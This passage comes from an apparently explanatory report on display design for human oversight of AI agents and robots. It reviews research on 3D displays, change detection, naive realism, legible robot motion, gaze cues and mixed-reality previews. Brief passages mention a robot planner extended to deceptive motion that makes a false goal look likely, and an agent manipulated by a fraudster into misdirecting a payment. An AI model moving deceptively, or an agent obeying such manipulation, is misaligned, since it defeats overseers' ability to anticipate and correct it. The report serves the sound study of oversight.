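The distance appears once in the first formula and, in effect, twice in the second. Suppose the viewpoint is 1 km above a calm sea and f is 100 mm. A square patch of water, 1 km on each side, has its near edge 2 km away. On the screen, that edge is 50 mm wide and the patch is 16.7 mm deep. If the near edge is 4 km away instead, its width halves to 25 mm, but the depth of the patch shrinks to 5 mm, less than a third of what it was.

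A viewer who cross-scales sees that the width has halved and expects the depth to have halved too, from its earlier size to 8.3 mm. She sees only 5 mm, so she concludes that the patch is about 0.6 km deep (5/8.3). With the near edge at 8 km, she would conclude by the same reasoning that it is a third of a kilometre deep. If the patch is the gap between a friendly ship and an unknown one, she thinks the ships are much closer together than they are.

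Smallman and colleagues suggest that the same error explains why people underestimate distances in the real world. The error is evidently hard to notice, since Smallman and St. John report that it appeared in 71% of line drawings by a large sample of psychology students, and in diagrams that an expert drew for a perception textbook. They argue that people judge distance accurately within arm's reach because their own movements constantly correct their estimates. A 3D display shows distances far beyond that range and offers no such correction.

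Adding realism does little to fix this. Normal vision uses about ten depth cues, but a still perspective picture may have as few as three: near objects hide far ones, parallel lines converge, and surfaces are shaded. Designers can add haze or surface texture, but Smallman and colleagues say that these make a display more attractive without helping people locate objects. Even a display with all ten cues would only match ordinary vision, which has errors of its own.

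### Orient and operate

Real tasks usually need both kinds of judgment. To study one such task, Smallman and colleagues asked participants to place a chain of radio antennas across hilly country, out of the enemy's sight. Participants did better with a flat map than with a 3D view, apparently because they spent most of their time on fine placement, where a small shift could expose an antenna. In a follow-up, participants chose among three routes, one of which was much better because it followed canyons and skirted hilltops. They picked that route much faster with the 3D view.

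The group derived a rule from these two results, which they call "orient and operate". A user first looks at a 3D view to understand the layout, then switches to a flat view to measure, place or move things. Participants who had both views side by side did best in the antenna task, but only by a small margin. Smallman and colleagues suspected that people lost time finding their place again each time they looked from one view to the other, and suggested adding landmarks shared by both views.

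*Visualization Task Performance with 2D, 3D, and Combination Displays* reports broadly similar results from another set of experiments, so the rule doesn't rest entirely on the Navy group's own tasks. The 3D displays worked well for approximate navigation and positioning when they included cues such as shadows, but generally failed at tasks that required precision. Some displays that combined 2D and 3D did better at precise tasks than either kind alone.

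### Lifelike icons and military symbols

The Navy prototype drew each aircraft and ship as a tiny lifelike icon, where conventional displays use abstract symbols. Users preferred the icons and expected to do better with them. Smallman and colleagues compared the two in tests of naming, memory and visual search. They found that symbols were better for identifying the platform (the type of ship or aircraft) and its affiliation, such as friendly or hostile. Icons were better for showing which way something was heading and whether it was an aircraft or a ship.

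Abstract symbols are better than realistic icons for identifying aircraft. Real aircraft look alike, and realistic icons preserve that resemblance, whereas designers can make symbols as distinct as they like. Smallman and St. John describe further problems with perspective views. A small icon may represent a small aircraft or a distant one. The direction an icon points on the screen depends on both the aircraft's heading and its pitch, so an aircraft flying level to the southeast can look as if it is going the same way as one descending to the east.

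That article presents heading as easier to read from symbols and does not mention the earlier finding that icons convey it better. Both claims could be true if icons show heading well in general but become ambiguous in steep perspective. Still, a reader who knew only the article would think that lifelike icons were worse than symbols in every respect.

The group then tried to combine the strengths of symbols and icons in a "symbicon", which places the interior of a standard military symbol inside a simplified, cartoon-like outline of the aircraft or ship. The outline points in the direction of travel and shows whether the craft flies or floats, and the interior gives its exact type and affiliation. In a visual search experiment, symbicons were as good as or better than both symbols and icons for all four attributes. The outline was the useful part of the realism, so the designers could discard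 the surface detail.

### Noticing what has changed

Pictorial realism concerns a scene at one moment, but much of an overseer's work is noticing events. Research on change blindness, the failure to notice visible changes, gives reason to doubt that anyone watching a display will see an important change. Yet most monitoring displays are designed on that assumption and show only the current situation as it unfolds. In one experiment that Smallman and St. John retell, a researcher asked pedestrians for directions. During each conversation, two men carried a door between the researcher and the pedestrian, and a different person took the researcher's place behind it. Most of the pedestrians did not notice.

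*Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* (Smallman and St. John, 2005) reviews two experiments on the same problem in naval air warfare. In the first, undergraduates watched 13 or 40 aircraft on a map and reported the most threatening changes, both while watching and after a minute of mental arithmetic. With only the map, they correctly identified 34% of the critical changes. Their confidence in their ability to do the task fell by 26% after they tried it, so they had evidently expected to do better.

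Other participants had software that detected changes automatically. For one group, it listed the changes in a plain table, and for another, it also drew red circles around the aircraft concerned. A third group used CHEX (Change History EXplicit), which lists each change in a sortable table with its time, the aircraft's number and a short description. Selecting a row highlights the aircraft on the map. On the crowded map, participants with CHEX identified changes 80% faster than those with the map alone and 40% faster than those with red circles. The circles added clutter, and because they all looked the same, they did not show what had happened.

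The second experiment compared CHEX with instant replay, which many users and specialists in display design had expected to work well. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005) recruited 35 people, mostly through classified advertisements and local universities, and gave each one of five displays. Each participant monitored about 50 aircraft during three 15-minute scenarios. Each scenario contained an average of 36 significant changes, such as an aircraft dropping suddenly, turning towards the participant's own ship or crossing a line 50 miles from it. Five times per scenario, the screen went blank for 30 or 120 seconds while the aircraft kept moving.

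| Display | What it added to the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Map only | Nothing | About 60% of changes reported |
| Replay | The period since the start of the last interruption, at 20 times normal speed | About 60% reported, with the slowest responses |
| Replay with markers | Red triangles on changed aircraft, during the replay only | Nearly 80% reported |
| Lasting markers | Red triangles that stayed until the participant reported the change | Few misses, but the most wrong descriptions of changes |
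| CHEX | A table of changes linked to the map | 100% reported, with the fewest errors and fastest responses |

People with only the map took 17 seconds on average to report a change that happened while they were watching, and 23 seconds for one that happened during an interruption. With replay they took 22 and 32 seconds, and with CHEX they took 1 and 10 seconds. Across all changes, participants with CHEX were 57% faster than those with the map alone.

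People with replay were slower than people with no tool, but both groups reported about 60% of the changes. Part of the delay came from the replay itself. It ran at 20 times normal speed, so a two-minute interruption took six seconds to replay. But the button always went back to the start of the last interruption, so pressing it again two minutes later took 12 seconds. Participants pressed it more than 30 times in a scenario with only five interruptions, and they still had to spot the changes by eye at that speed.

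However, CHEX also had an automatic detector, which plain replay lacked, so the gap between them mainly shows that a detector outperforms unaided people. A fairer test of temporal realism compares the three displays that shared the detector. Participants missed fewer changes when the red triangles stayed on the live map than when they appeared only in the replay. With the lasting markers, participants still had to guess what each aircraft had done, and replay helped little with that. Only CHEX gave this information explicitly in writing. Even among displays with the same detector, replaying events was less useful than describing them in text.

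Smallman and St. John have also said that people actively watching a busy display detect changes at a rate near chance. That fits the first experiment better than the second. In the second, participants with only the map caught 70% of the changes that happened while they were watching and, according to St. John and Smallman, missed up to 48% of those that happened during interruptions. More than half of the changes in the second experiment were crossings of distance lines, which people could often infer from an aircraft's current position.

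The group that ran these tests had also developed CHEX, and participants had little to do besides find changes. In a later air-warfare simulation by other researchers, participants also had to make decisions to protect their ship, and CHEX left them more likely to miss changes. A table at the side of the screen, like CHEX, helps only if the overseer has time to look at it.

### The theory of naive realism

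Users had repeatedly preferred displays that made them perform worse. Smallman and St. John blamed naive realism, a misplaced faith in what people can get from a realistic display. They traced this faith to everyday experience. When people open their eyes, a complete and detailed world seems to appear at once, as if on a screen inside the head. A designer who believes vision works this way will assume that a display only needs to show a faithful picture.

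The first misconception is that perception is easy. The brain works hard to interpret an image, but people are unaware of that work. Smallman and St. John tell how Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, assigned an undergraduate in 1967 to make a computer interpret a visual scene as a summer project. The student failed, and machine vision took decades of further work. As a remedy, Smallman and St. John propose caricature, which means removing detail the task doesn't need and exaggerating the detail it does need, as symbicons do.

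People also believe that perception is accurate. An image can match many scenes, so the brain must rely on assumptions, such as that light comes from above or that depth shrinks as fast as width. These assumptions usually work well enough that nobody notices them. The remedy here is to tell users gently about the error they are likely to make. The warning that objects in a car's mirror are closer than they appear is a poor model because it leaves out how much closer they are and what the driver should do. The group was testing a graphic that showed the probable size of a distance error and let the user move to a view with less distortion.

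The third misconception is that perception is complete. People take in little beyond what they need at the moment, but designers can unobtrusively supply what they miss, as CHEX does. A window that pops up over the map hides other aircraft and interrupts the user whether or not the news matters. How unobtrusive the information should be depends on the task. For people supervising a mission, St. John and Smallman found it better to put new messages directly on the map and hide only the old ones.

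The evidence that realism can hurt performance is stronger than the evidence for this explanation of why people want it. The fall in confidence after the first change-detection task suggests that participants had overrated their eyesight. Participants also used replay as often in the last scenario as in the first, and St. John and colleagues infer that they still had faith in it. But participants had no other tool, and the researchers do not describe telling them during the test which changes they had missed, so they might reasonably have kept using replay even if they doubted it. Testing whether people can learn which display serves them better would require experiments that let them choose.

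Smallman and St. John accept that there are other reasons to want realism. Users may fear that a designer who simplifies a display will remove something they need, and the designer may do so. Training simulators can also need realism, because the details of the experience can be part of the task. Firefighters, for example, have to learn to cope with smoke, heat and noise, which an abstract diagram would not teach them. They also do not want a return to sparse, unattractive screens. A later article on the theory, *Naïve Realism* (2011), makes the moderate claim that increasing realism often impairs performance.

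### What carries over to AI systems

The results on attention should carry over most readily, because they concern the person watching. If people miss aircraft that turn towards their own ship, they will probably also miss a brief mistake by a robot or software agent, even if the display shows it faithfully. The finance manager from the earlier example could replay her agent's whole morning and still overlook that it had paid an invoice twice, but a line in a table stating this would be harder to miss.

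The results on distance apply where an AI controls things that have physical positions, such as drones or warehouse vehicles. A designer who displays invoices in a 3D office has to invent positions for them. Perspective views helped people grasp real terrain more quickly in these experiments, but they have no obvious equivalent benefit for invoices.

Change tables can also help people oversee AI systems, but the important changes are much harder to detect there. The researchers had decided in advance which events were significant, and their simulation could detect all of them. Someone overseeing an AI system also has to catch errors that nobody defined in advance, and the detector may be wrong. St. John and Smallman acknowledge that automatic detection raises problems of trust and reliability, and suggest simple tripwires that draw attention to an event and leave the judgment to the user.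 For the finance manager, one tripwire could flag any invoice number that appears twice.

But the CHEX experiments did not include a detector that failed, so they don't give an estimate of F, the rate at which people accept wrong output. To estimate F, a researcher would have to leave some real changes out of the table and add some false ones, then see whether people using CHEX still looked at the map.

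## Weather maps and terrain views: preferring realism and performing worse

People who supervise AI systems often choose or configure their own displays. The finance manager can decide whether to keep the log, the status table or the animated clerk on her main screen. That choice is useful only if she knows which display helps her find errors, but users of the Navy displays often preferred the ones that made them slower or less accurate. Later experiments tested directly whether people know which displays help them, by recording both their opinions of the displays and their performance with them.

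### Reading weather maps

In *Choosing and Using Geospatial Displays*, Hegarty, Smallman and Stull (2012) use the term "metarepresentational competence" for understanding how to fit a display to a task. They ran three experiments with weather maps. In the first, undergraduates did a comprehension task with maps that showed different numbers of extraneous variables, which the task did not require. For example, temperature is extraneous when the task is to work out wind direction from differences in air pressure. The students also judged which maps were more effective.

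Extraneous variables slowed the students down and led to more errors. Even so, about a third of the time, the students favoured complex maps that looked more realistic. This falls short of a general preference for realism, since they did not favour those maps the rest of the time. If the complex map slowed everyone by six seconds per question, letting people use whichever map they favoured would add about two seconds per question on average, while giving everyone the complex map would add six.

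The second experiment tracked where students looked. With the complex, realistic maps, their eyes stopped more often on irrelevant regions, as one would expect if the extra detail distracted them. Their eyes also stopped more often on the regions they needed, so the clutter apparently made the useful information harder to read as well as harder to find.

Redesigned weather maps support this interpretation. In *The Cognitive Science of Visual-Spatial Displays*, Hegarty (2011) describes how she and other researchers improved a map that people used to infer wind direction. They muted the temperature colours and made the pressure systems stand out, then ran a computer model that predicts which parts of an image attract the eye. They repeated this until the model predicted that people would look at the pressure systems and the arrow marking the relevant place. People then did the task faster and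 more accurately. But according to *Thinking About the Weather* (2010), an experiment with weather maps, where people look depends mainly on the task and their knowledge of weather, and good design also makes information easier to process once they are looking at it. An overseer can look straight at a wrong figure without taking it in, so tracking her gaze is an incomplete test of an interface.

The third experiment compared students with experienced meteorologists. The meteorologists were as likely as the students to prefer geographically complex maps, and more likely to choose maps with extraneous weather variables. Despite their experience, they were also slower and less accurate with complex maps than with simple ones.

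The meteorologists may have had a good reason to prefer at least the extra weather variables. Hegarty says in the Association for Psychological Science's *For Map Users, Less May Be More* that a forecaster might take longer to judge one variable on a fuller map, yet gain a deeper understanding that helps him anticipate tomorrow's weather. Her experiments could not detect such a benefit because they scored answers to focused questions rather than forecasts.

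Experts misjudge displays in other fields too. Hegarty recalls that statisticians disparaged pie charts for much of the twentieth century, until experiments found that they were as good as divided bars for some tasks and better for others. *Preference-Performance Dissociation in Golf Putting* lists several examples from interface design. In one, computer professionals' preferences among interfaces for selecting groceries did not match how long they took to use them. In another, 87 undergraduates searched for information on a computer, and their satisfaction was only weakly related to their accuracy and efficiency. Asking even very experienced overseers which dashboard they like is therefore a poor substitute for measuring which problems they catch.

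### Planning a concealed route

In the 2011 article *Naïve Realism*, Smallman and Cook tested the theory of naive realism by asking people to lay hidden routes across realistic terrain and to judge how well concealed a route was. They varied the display's format and fidelity. Participants said which format they thought was best before and after the task, and the researchers compared these opinions with participants' performance and spatial ability, the ability to picture and mentally manipulate shapes and positions.

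Participants generally expected to do better with more realism than they needed. Less realistic terrain helped because it revealed the overall layout of the scene, which they needed to lay a well-concealed route.

The overall layout probably matters so much because large landforms can hide a walker from much farther away than small ones can. Suppose an observer stands 300 metres above a flat valley floor, with a walker on the floor 2 km away. The line of sight to the walker's feet drops 150 metres per kilometre. A 200-metre ridge between them hides her feet if it is within about 1.3 km of her, but a three-metre mound has to be within 20 metres. Ridges and valleys therefore determine most of a route's concealment, and a display that draws every mound and gully can make them harder to pick out. The small features still matter if the walker needs somewhere to crouch.

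The experiments also tested whether feedback could correct people's intuitions about realism. The feedback was implicit in the first experiment and explicit in the second. Implicit feedback generally means that people have to infer from doing the task how well they are doing. People with high spatial ability brought their intuitions into line with their performance after implicit feedback alone, but those with low spatial ability did so only when the feedback was salient and explicit.

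The two kinds of feedback were tested in separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments may have contributed to the result. But the result fits the Navy experiment in which participants kept using replay to the end, apparently without explicit feedback.

### Detail that helped

Some tasks do benefit from lifelike detail. In *Is simpler always better?* (Stevens and Carlson, 2019), 60 people memorised either a detailed satellite map or a schematic map of an unfamiliar place. They then made judgments of relative direction, which typically means imagining standing at one landmark, facing a second, and saying in which direction a third lies. The satellite group was more accurate and more confident.

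The researchers had predicted this because the task requires people to imagine a place from new viewpoints, and they thought perceptual detail would help people form a flexible mental picture of it. The weather-map students had to find a specific fact on a map, so unneeded detail gave them more to search through. When someone has to remember a place, the same kind of detail may make each part of it look distinctive. An overseer who has to take over a drone after its navigation fails may need to remember the area this way, even if a plain map would be better for checking the drone's route.

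Confidence and accuracy rose together in this experiment, so the extra confidence was at least partly justified. But group averages do not show whether participants were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Overseers need that difference in confidence to know when to double-check.

Realistic pictures can also raise confidence without good reason. In experiments reviewed by Padilla et al. (2018), people rated scientific articles as more scientific when they came with three-dimensional brain images than with flat images or diagrams. A polished rendering of a robot's plan could similarly make the plan look better founded.

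According to *Are realistic details important for learning with visualizations*, reviews suggest that realistic detail can help people learn concrete, visual information, but either does not help or hinders comprehension and inference. A lifelike picture might therefore help a technician learn to recognise a worn robot gripper, but would not help her work out why the robot chose the wrong shelf. Some studies found that realism particularly helped learners with high spatial ability.

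### Detail that cost time but not accuracy

*Evaluating the Effect of Display Realism on Natural Resource Decision Making* (Chong, 2018) tested interactive maps on a practical decision. All 40 participants were students, although the abstract calls them resource managers. Chong counted 20 of them as experts because they were graduate students with experience of resource management and mapping software. The other 20 were undergraduates with neither. Participants followed written guidelines to rank possible sites for a land-management project, using map layers for vegetation, roads, slope and rainfall. Each did the task once with a flat map and once with a 3D terrain model covered in aerial photographs. Chong designed the task to require no elevation data, so the added realism was irrelevant to it.

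Software errors spoiled two people's scores. The other 38 took an average of 701 seconds with the flat map and 834 with the 3D one. Their rankings were 92% accurate with the flat map and 96% with the 3D map, which was not a statistically significant difference. Many had perfect scores. They had no time limit and earned a bonus for correct answers, so they could spend extra time checking their work. A supervisor with 400 payments to approve before lunch can't take that extra time, so a slow display might lead her to make more mistakes.

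The order of the displays mattered at least as much as their realism. The table shows approximate times calculated from Chong's published averages. His statistics imply that 18 people started with the 3D map and 20 with the flat one.

| Order | Time with flat map | Time with 3D map |
|---|---|---|
| Flat map first | 810 seconds | 760 seconds |
| 3D map first | 580 seconds | 910 seconds |

Both groups were faster the second time. Averaged over the two orders, practice saved about 190 seconds and the flat map saved about 140. Chong suggests that starting with the 3D map helped people learn the task better. The figures fit that, but they also fit the simpler explanation that practice and the flat map each save time. Either way, if an organisation switches its overseers to a new display and they speed up, it can't attribute the speedup to the display unless other overseers switched in the opposite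 direction.

The graduate students often turned the 3D map to look straight down on it, which made it resemble the flat one. The undergraduates rotated it more. Chong concludes that realism hindered novices more than experts, but the evidence is thin, since the 3D map slowed the experts by about 118 seconds and the novices by about 148.

Participants were poor judges of their own performance, but their mistakes did not all favour realism. Of the 38 participants, 29 believed they had been faster with the flat map. Only 20 people in total correctly named their faster display, so at least nine of those 29 were wrong. Chong identifies seven people who were faster with the flat map without realising it and counts them as cases of naive realism, although six of them thought they had been equally fast with both. More people therefore erred in favour of the flat map than in favour of the realistic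 display.

They were even worse at judging their accuracy, and only 12 correctly named the display they had been more accurate with. Sixteen thought it was the 3D map. Chong first reports that 13 of these had been more accurate with the flat map, but later says that most of the people who misjudged their accuracy had done equally well with both. If the later description is right, they overrated the realistic display but lost no accuracy by using it. Many of the graduate students also said that the elevation data had helped them, although the task did not use it, much as the meteorologists had chosen extra variables. Neither group was significantly more confident with either display.

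A preference for realism can also be harmless. In *The influence of landmark visualization style on task performance* (2024), people used a mobile map to find their way through an unfamiliar part of a city. The map showed landmark buildings as either realistic or abstract 3D models. Afterwards, 82.6% preferred the realistic buildings and 8.7% the abstract ones, but people made similar numbers of wrong turns and took about as long with either version. Nearly everyone navigated well, so a harder route might have revealed a difference. In *The interaction between map complexity and crowd movement on navigation decisions*, people made more wrong choices with complex maps than with simple ones, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and they decided equally quickly with both.

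### Which details are relevant to an overseer

These results conflict less when we consider what each task required. Detail helped people remember a place from several viewpoints, but it made them slower or less accurate when they needed one variable from a map or the broad shape of a landscape. Hegarty concludes that no display is best for every task. Tables, for example, are better than graphs for looking up a specific value but worse for noticing a trend.

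An overseer doesn't always know in advance what information she will need, so limiting a display to the variables for known errors makes unknown ones harder to find. A supplier's bank details are extraneous when she is checking for duplicate invoice numbers, but they are the only evidence if a fraudster has persuaded the agent to pay a real supplier's invoice into a new account. Similarly, nobody had asked about the pattern among young offenders that appeared as odd lines of dots in Shneiderman's display.

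This justifies giving overseers access to more variables, but it does not justify pictorial realism. The meteorologists' two preferences look alike in the results, but an additional variable may show an overseer an unexpected error, while the grain of the clerk's desk can't because it does not depend on anything the agent did.

Additional variables also compete for attention. *Quantitative effects of overlay clutter and information access effort* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2024) describes how overlaying two maps from different databases saves the viewer from looking back and forth, but adds clutter that makes it harder to concentrate on either. The manager could start with the few columns she needs for routine checks and open the rest when something looks odd, though she would have to notice that from those few columns.

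### Why overseers seldom get the feedback they need

Smallman and Cook's participants could correct their intuitions because the task gave them feedback. Oversight often provides no such feedback, because an overseer who misses an error usually doesn't learn that she missed it. Suppose the agent makes 20 wrong payments in each of two months. The manager catches eight in the first month, when she watches the animated clerk, and 14 in the second, when she reads the log. She doesn't know that the total was the same in both months, so she may conclude that the agent has got worse, or even that the clerk somehow reduces its errors.

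Explicit feedback requires someone who knows the right answers. A colleague could plant errors in a test copy of the payment records, then tell the manager how many she caught with each display. Ten errors per display would be too few, since the difference between catching four with the clerk and seven with the log could easily be luck. If she caught 20 of 50 with the clerk and 35 of 50 with the log, the difference would be about three times its standard error. The colleague should also count the correct payments she rejected, because she could catch every planted error by rejecting everything, and should alternate the displays so that practice does not favour one of them.

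Training may also help people choose better displays. Padilla et al. describe a task in which participants judging terrorism threats tended to pick familiar, map-like displays over ones that suited the task better. In a later study with the same task, people chose effective displays more often after they were trained to match a display to a task. But explanations don't always correct a misreading. In another experiment that Padilla et al. review, people read the bars on a temperature forecast as the day's high and low, even though a key beside the chart explained that the bars showed uncertainty.

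## Robots that show their intentions through gaze, motion and simulated previews

Someone overseeing a robot arm can guess where it is going and see within seconds whether she was right, which is feedback that someone checking payments rarely gets. An early guess is also useful, because a stop button helps only if she presses it before the arm hits something. Roboticists have tried to give people more time by making a robot's path, its gaze or a simulated preview reveal the next movement. If human-like and realistic cues driven by the system's own state help overseers, they should help here, because a designer can tie each cue to what the robot is about to do.

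### Motion that reveals its goal

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separates two properties that roboticists had tended to treat as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Similarly, the usual scrawl people use in a diary is predictable to anyone who knows them, but they form their letters more carefully when someone else has to read them.

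Suppose two cups stand close together on a table and a robot reaches for the right-hand one. The predictable path runs straight to the cup, but for the first part of it an observer can't tell which cup the robot is reaching for. If the hand swings out to the right first, she can rule out the left cup sooner, although she would not have expected the detour.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model the observer's reasoning with Bayes' rule. The observer assumes that the robot prefers efficient paths, so she gives each possible goal a probability proportional to

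P(goal) × exp(−C(path so far) − V(hand, goal)) / exp(−V(start, goal))

P(goal) is how likely she thought the goal was before the robot moved. C is the cost of the path so far, for example its length, and V is the lowest cost of getting from a given point to the goal. The fraction compares reaching the goal by the observed path with going there directly. A goal becomes less likely when the observed path would be an inefficient way to reach it.

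In a numerical example, the hand starts 40 cm in front of the midpoint between the two cups, which are 20 cm apart. Both cups are equally likely at first, and every 5 cm of path adds one unit of cost. The straight path is 41.2 cm long. A path that swings right, passing 8 cm and then 12 cm from the centre line, is 43.7 cm long. The table shows the probability the observer assigns to the correct cup.

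| Distance the hand has moved forward | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 58% | 73% |
| 20 cm | 71% | 87% |

The detour adds 6% to the length of the path. If the hand moves at about 10 cm per second and the observer wants to be 70% sure before she acts, she can act nearly a second earlier with the curved path.

A planner that looks for legible paths needs a score to maximise. Dragan and Srinivasa use a weighted average, over the whole movement, of the probability that the observer gives the true goal. Early moments count more:

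legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be the time left until the movement ends. The planner starts with the straight path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the score. This produces the kind of exaggeration that animators use, even though it isn't explicitly programmed. With three cups in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because any bend would suggest one of the others. The planner may move the hand closer to a nearby obstacle than people expect, and an overseer could mistake that for an impending collision.

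Dragan and Srinivasa tested the model with videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a person whose head they had cropped out to hide his gaze. Some of the 432 people they recruited online stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew which of two objects the hand was reaching for. Earlier correct answers scored higher, and wrong answers scored zero. The average score was 6.75 with the legible paths and 5.73 with the predictable ones, while guessing at random times would have scored 2.5. The difference between the paths was statistically significant, but the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

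Other participants imagined how the hand would move and then rated how well the video matched. The straight path matched better for the dot and the person, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, each gave a different answer. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time. The model depends on what the observer considers efficient, and people disagreed about what was efficient for this robot.

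Exaggerating the path further can keep raising its legibility score in the model, but real observers eventually stop believing that the robot is after either object. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore capped the cost of the path. In the later tests, 297 people each watched the dot follow one of seven paths with progressively higher caps. Scores rose up to a cap of 40 and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those shown the path capped at 320 were less confident than those shown the one capped at 40, and more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither object.

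Legible paths helped least with the human character. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that people have such firm expectations of human movement that even a slight oddity lowers their confidence. If they are right, a humanoid robot can exaggerate its movements less than a plain mechanical arm can, which makes its intentions harder to signal this way.

Legible motion shows an overseer which object the planner has chosen. If she asked for the left cup, she can stop the arm before it closes on the right one. But the path doesn't show whether the gripper will hold the cup. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) also extends the same mathematics to deception. A planner that can make the true goal seem more likely to an observer can do the same for a false goal, at least until the arm has to turn toward the real one.

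### Gaze during handovers

Two people handing over an object have to agree on where and when it changes hands, usually without talking. For *Meet Me where I'm Gazing*, Moon, Zheng and colleagues (2014) first filmed 12 volunteers handing each other water bottles. In 68% of 120 handovers, the giver looked at the spot where the bottle would change hands. In another 13%, the giver looked at that spot and then up at the receiver's face.

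The researchers programmed both patterns into a PR2, a two-armed robot that indicated its gaze by turning its head. In a third version, the robot kept its head pointed at the floor while it reached out. They recruited 102 people at a university orientation event and analysed data from 96. Their timing analysis used only each person's first handover, because people reached sooner the second time.

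The robot took 2.02 seconds to pick up the bottle and hold it out. When its head pointed at the floor, people's hands crossed the edge of the table after 2.54 seconds on average, about half a second after the arm had stopped. When the robot looked at the handover spot, their hands crossed the edge after an average of 1.91 seconds, just before the arm stopped. When it also glanced at the person's face, the average was 2.26 seconds, not significantly different from either other average.

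Moon and colleagues think that the robot's gaze showed people where to reach before the arm got there. In later handover experiments, however, people reached even earlier when the robot looked steadily at their faces. Looking at someone's face doesn't show them where to reach, so gaze may work partly as a general signal to go ahead. People also have to notice the gaze, and 12 participants commented that they saw no difference between their two handovers.

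Of the 32 people who compared the two gaze patterns, 21 preferred the one with eye contact, although it did not make them faster. That majority could be due to chance, but it resembles people's preference for realistic displays that did not improve their performance.

Faster handovers suggest smoother teamwork but not better oversight, since none of the handovers contained an error for people to catch. Moon and colleagues point out that reaching early can even be unwanted, because someone who grabs the bottle before the gripper is ready to let go may pull hard, drop it and blame the robot. People may also follow a robot's gaze when they have reason not to. In *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers Improve Compliance With Gaze Communication* (Admoni, Dragan and colleagues, 2014), a robot held on to an object until it had finished directing its gaze. The delay made people more aware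 of the gaze and more likely to comply with it, even when this meant doing something counterintuitive. Such compliance helps when the robot is right, but an overseer also has to resist the cue when it is wrong.

### Previews in mixed reality

A preview can show an overseer a robot arm's whole path before the arm moves. *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2017) tested such previews with Baxter, an industrial robot, and Microsoft's HoloLens, a headset that draws three-dimensional graphics over the wearer's view of the real world. Participants had to tell safe plans from unsafe ones, which makes this experiment closer to oversight than the handovers are.

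Each of 32 novices judged in three ways whether the same 14 robot arm movements would hit blocks on a table. All the movements had the same start and end points, and some would hit the blocks. The blocks partly hid each other, so nobody could see them all from one place. Without a preview, participants watched the arm move and pressed a button to stop it if they thought it was about to hit something. The monitor preview showed a model of the robot with its future arm positions in shades of blue, next to a depth camera's scan of the blocks, and participants changed the viewpoint with a mouse and keyboard. The headset preview showed the same blue arms among the real blocks, and participants could walk around them.

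| Interface | Correct judgments | Discrimination (d′) | Average time per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preview | 60% | 0.82 | Not comparable |
| Preview on a monitor | 66% | 0.94 | 19.4 seconds |
| Preview in the headset | 76% | 1.79 | 12.0 seconds |

The headset was significantly better than both alternatives, while the monitor was not significantly better than no preview. Rosen and colleagues report a 62% time saving over the monitor, but 12.0 seconds is 62% *of* 19.4 seconds, so the saving is 38%.

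The gain in d′ is the important result because it means these participants became better at telling colliding paths from safe ones, whereas the used-car buyers described earlier mostly became more willing to accept advice when they saw more of it. Someone with a d′ of 0.94 and no bias towards either answer would flag 68% of the colliding paths and 32% of the safe ones. With a d′ of 1.79, she would flag 81% of the colliding paths and 19% of the safe ones.

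It is less clear which part of the realism helped. The monitor and the headset differed in depth, in how people changed their viewpoint, and in whether they saw real blocks or a possibly noisy scan. Participants complained about steering with the mouse, and about a third said they liked being able to walk around the robot. A sharper scan with easier controls might narrow the gap. The researchers alternated the order of the monitor and the headset, but the version without a preview always came first, so practice may also have helped with the other two.

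Unlike the users of the Navy displays, these participants preferred the display they performed best with, the headset. All 32 enjoyed it most, and 30 would have chosen it for the task. But they rated the monitor lowest for helping them predict collisions, even though they did at least as well with it as with no preview.

### Decorative eyes and virtual bodies

Baxter could also display eyes, which its manufacturer, Rethink Robotics, included to make people more comfortable. Roesler and Onnasch note in *The Effect of Anthropomorphism and Failure Comprehensibility on Human-Robot Trust* that robot designers generally consider such human features beneficial. But when Onnasch and Hildebrandt studied a face on an industrial robot in 2021, they found that it could distract people from their task. The face had decorative eyes that did not correspond to the robot's movements. It also made people consider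 the robot less reliable, perhaps because the robot seemed less like a tool.

The contrast with the PR2 supports the view that a cue has to be connected to the robot's actions, though the comparison is imperfect because the robots, tasks and measures all differed. The PR2's head turned towards a place where the person had to act within a second or two, so looking at the head took little attention and gave useful information. Someone who looks at decorative eyes gets no information and has to look away from the arm.

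A human-like design may also make no difference to trust. In *Exploring the Effect of Anthropomorphic Design on Trust in Industrial Robots*, 65 people played a virtual assembly game with either a mechanical-looking robot or a human-like one. Trust rose in both groups as people worked with their robot, and the final ratings did not differ significantly. Experience with the robot seems to have mattered more than its appearance.

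Giving an agent a physical body is a stronger form of realism than giving it eyes. *Appearance* (McDonnell and Mutlu, 2021) describes a review of 65 studies that compared physical robots with virtual agents. In 78.5% of them, the physical version improved people's perceptions of the agent, their performance or both. That figure is weak evidence about oversight, because a study counts as an improvement even if people only liked the robot more. *Appearance* also describes a more relevant experiment, in which people reliably identified which adviser was an expert when a robot or a real person represented the adviser. They were less likely to choose an avatar's advice, whether or not the avatar represented the expert.

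*"Good Enough" Agents* (Rodriguez, 2023), a dissertation at the University of Illinois, tested whether people rely on a robot more appropriately when they share a virtual space with it. The 119 participants worked in a simulated warehouse, 60 on an ordinary screen and 59 in virtual reality, where they picked up trays with their hands. They checked whether each package contained the item on the order, using a noisy scanner image from which they could identify the item about 70% of the time. After their first decision, the robot sounded an alarm if it classified the item as wrong, and they then made a final decision. Each participant worked with four robots, which classified 24, 22, 18 and 12 out of 24 packages correctly.

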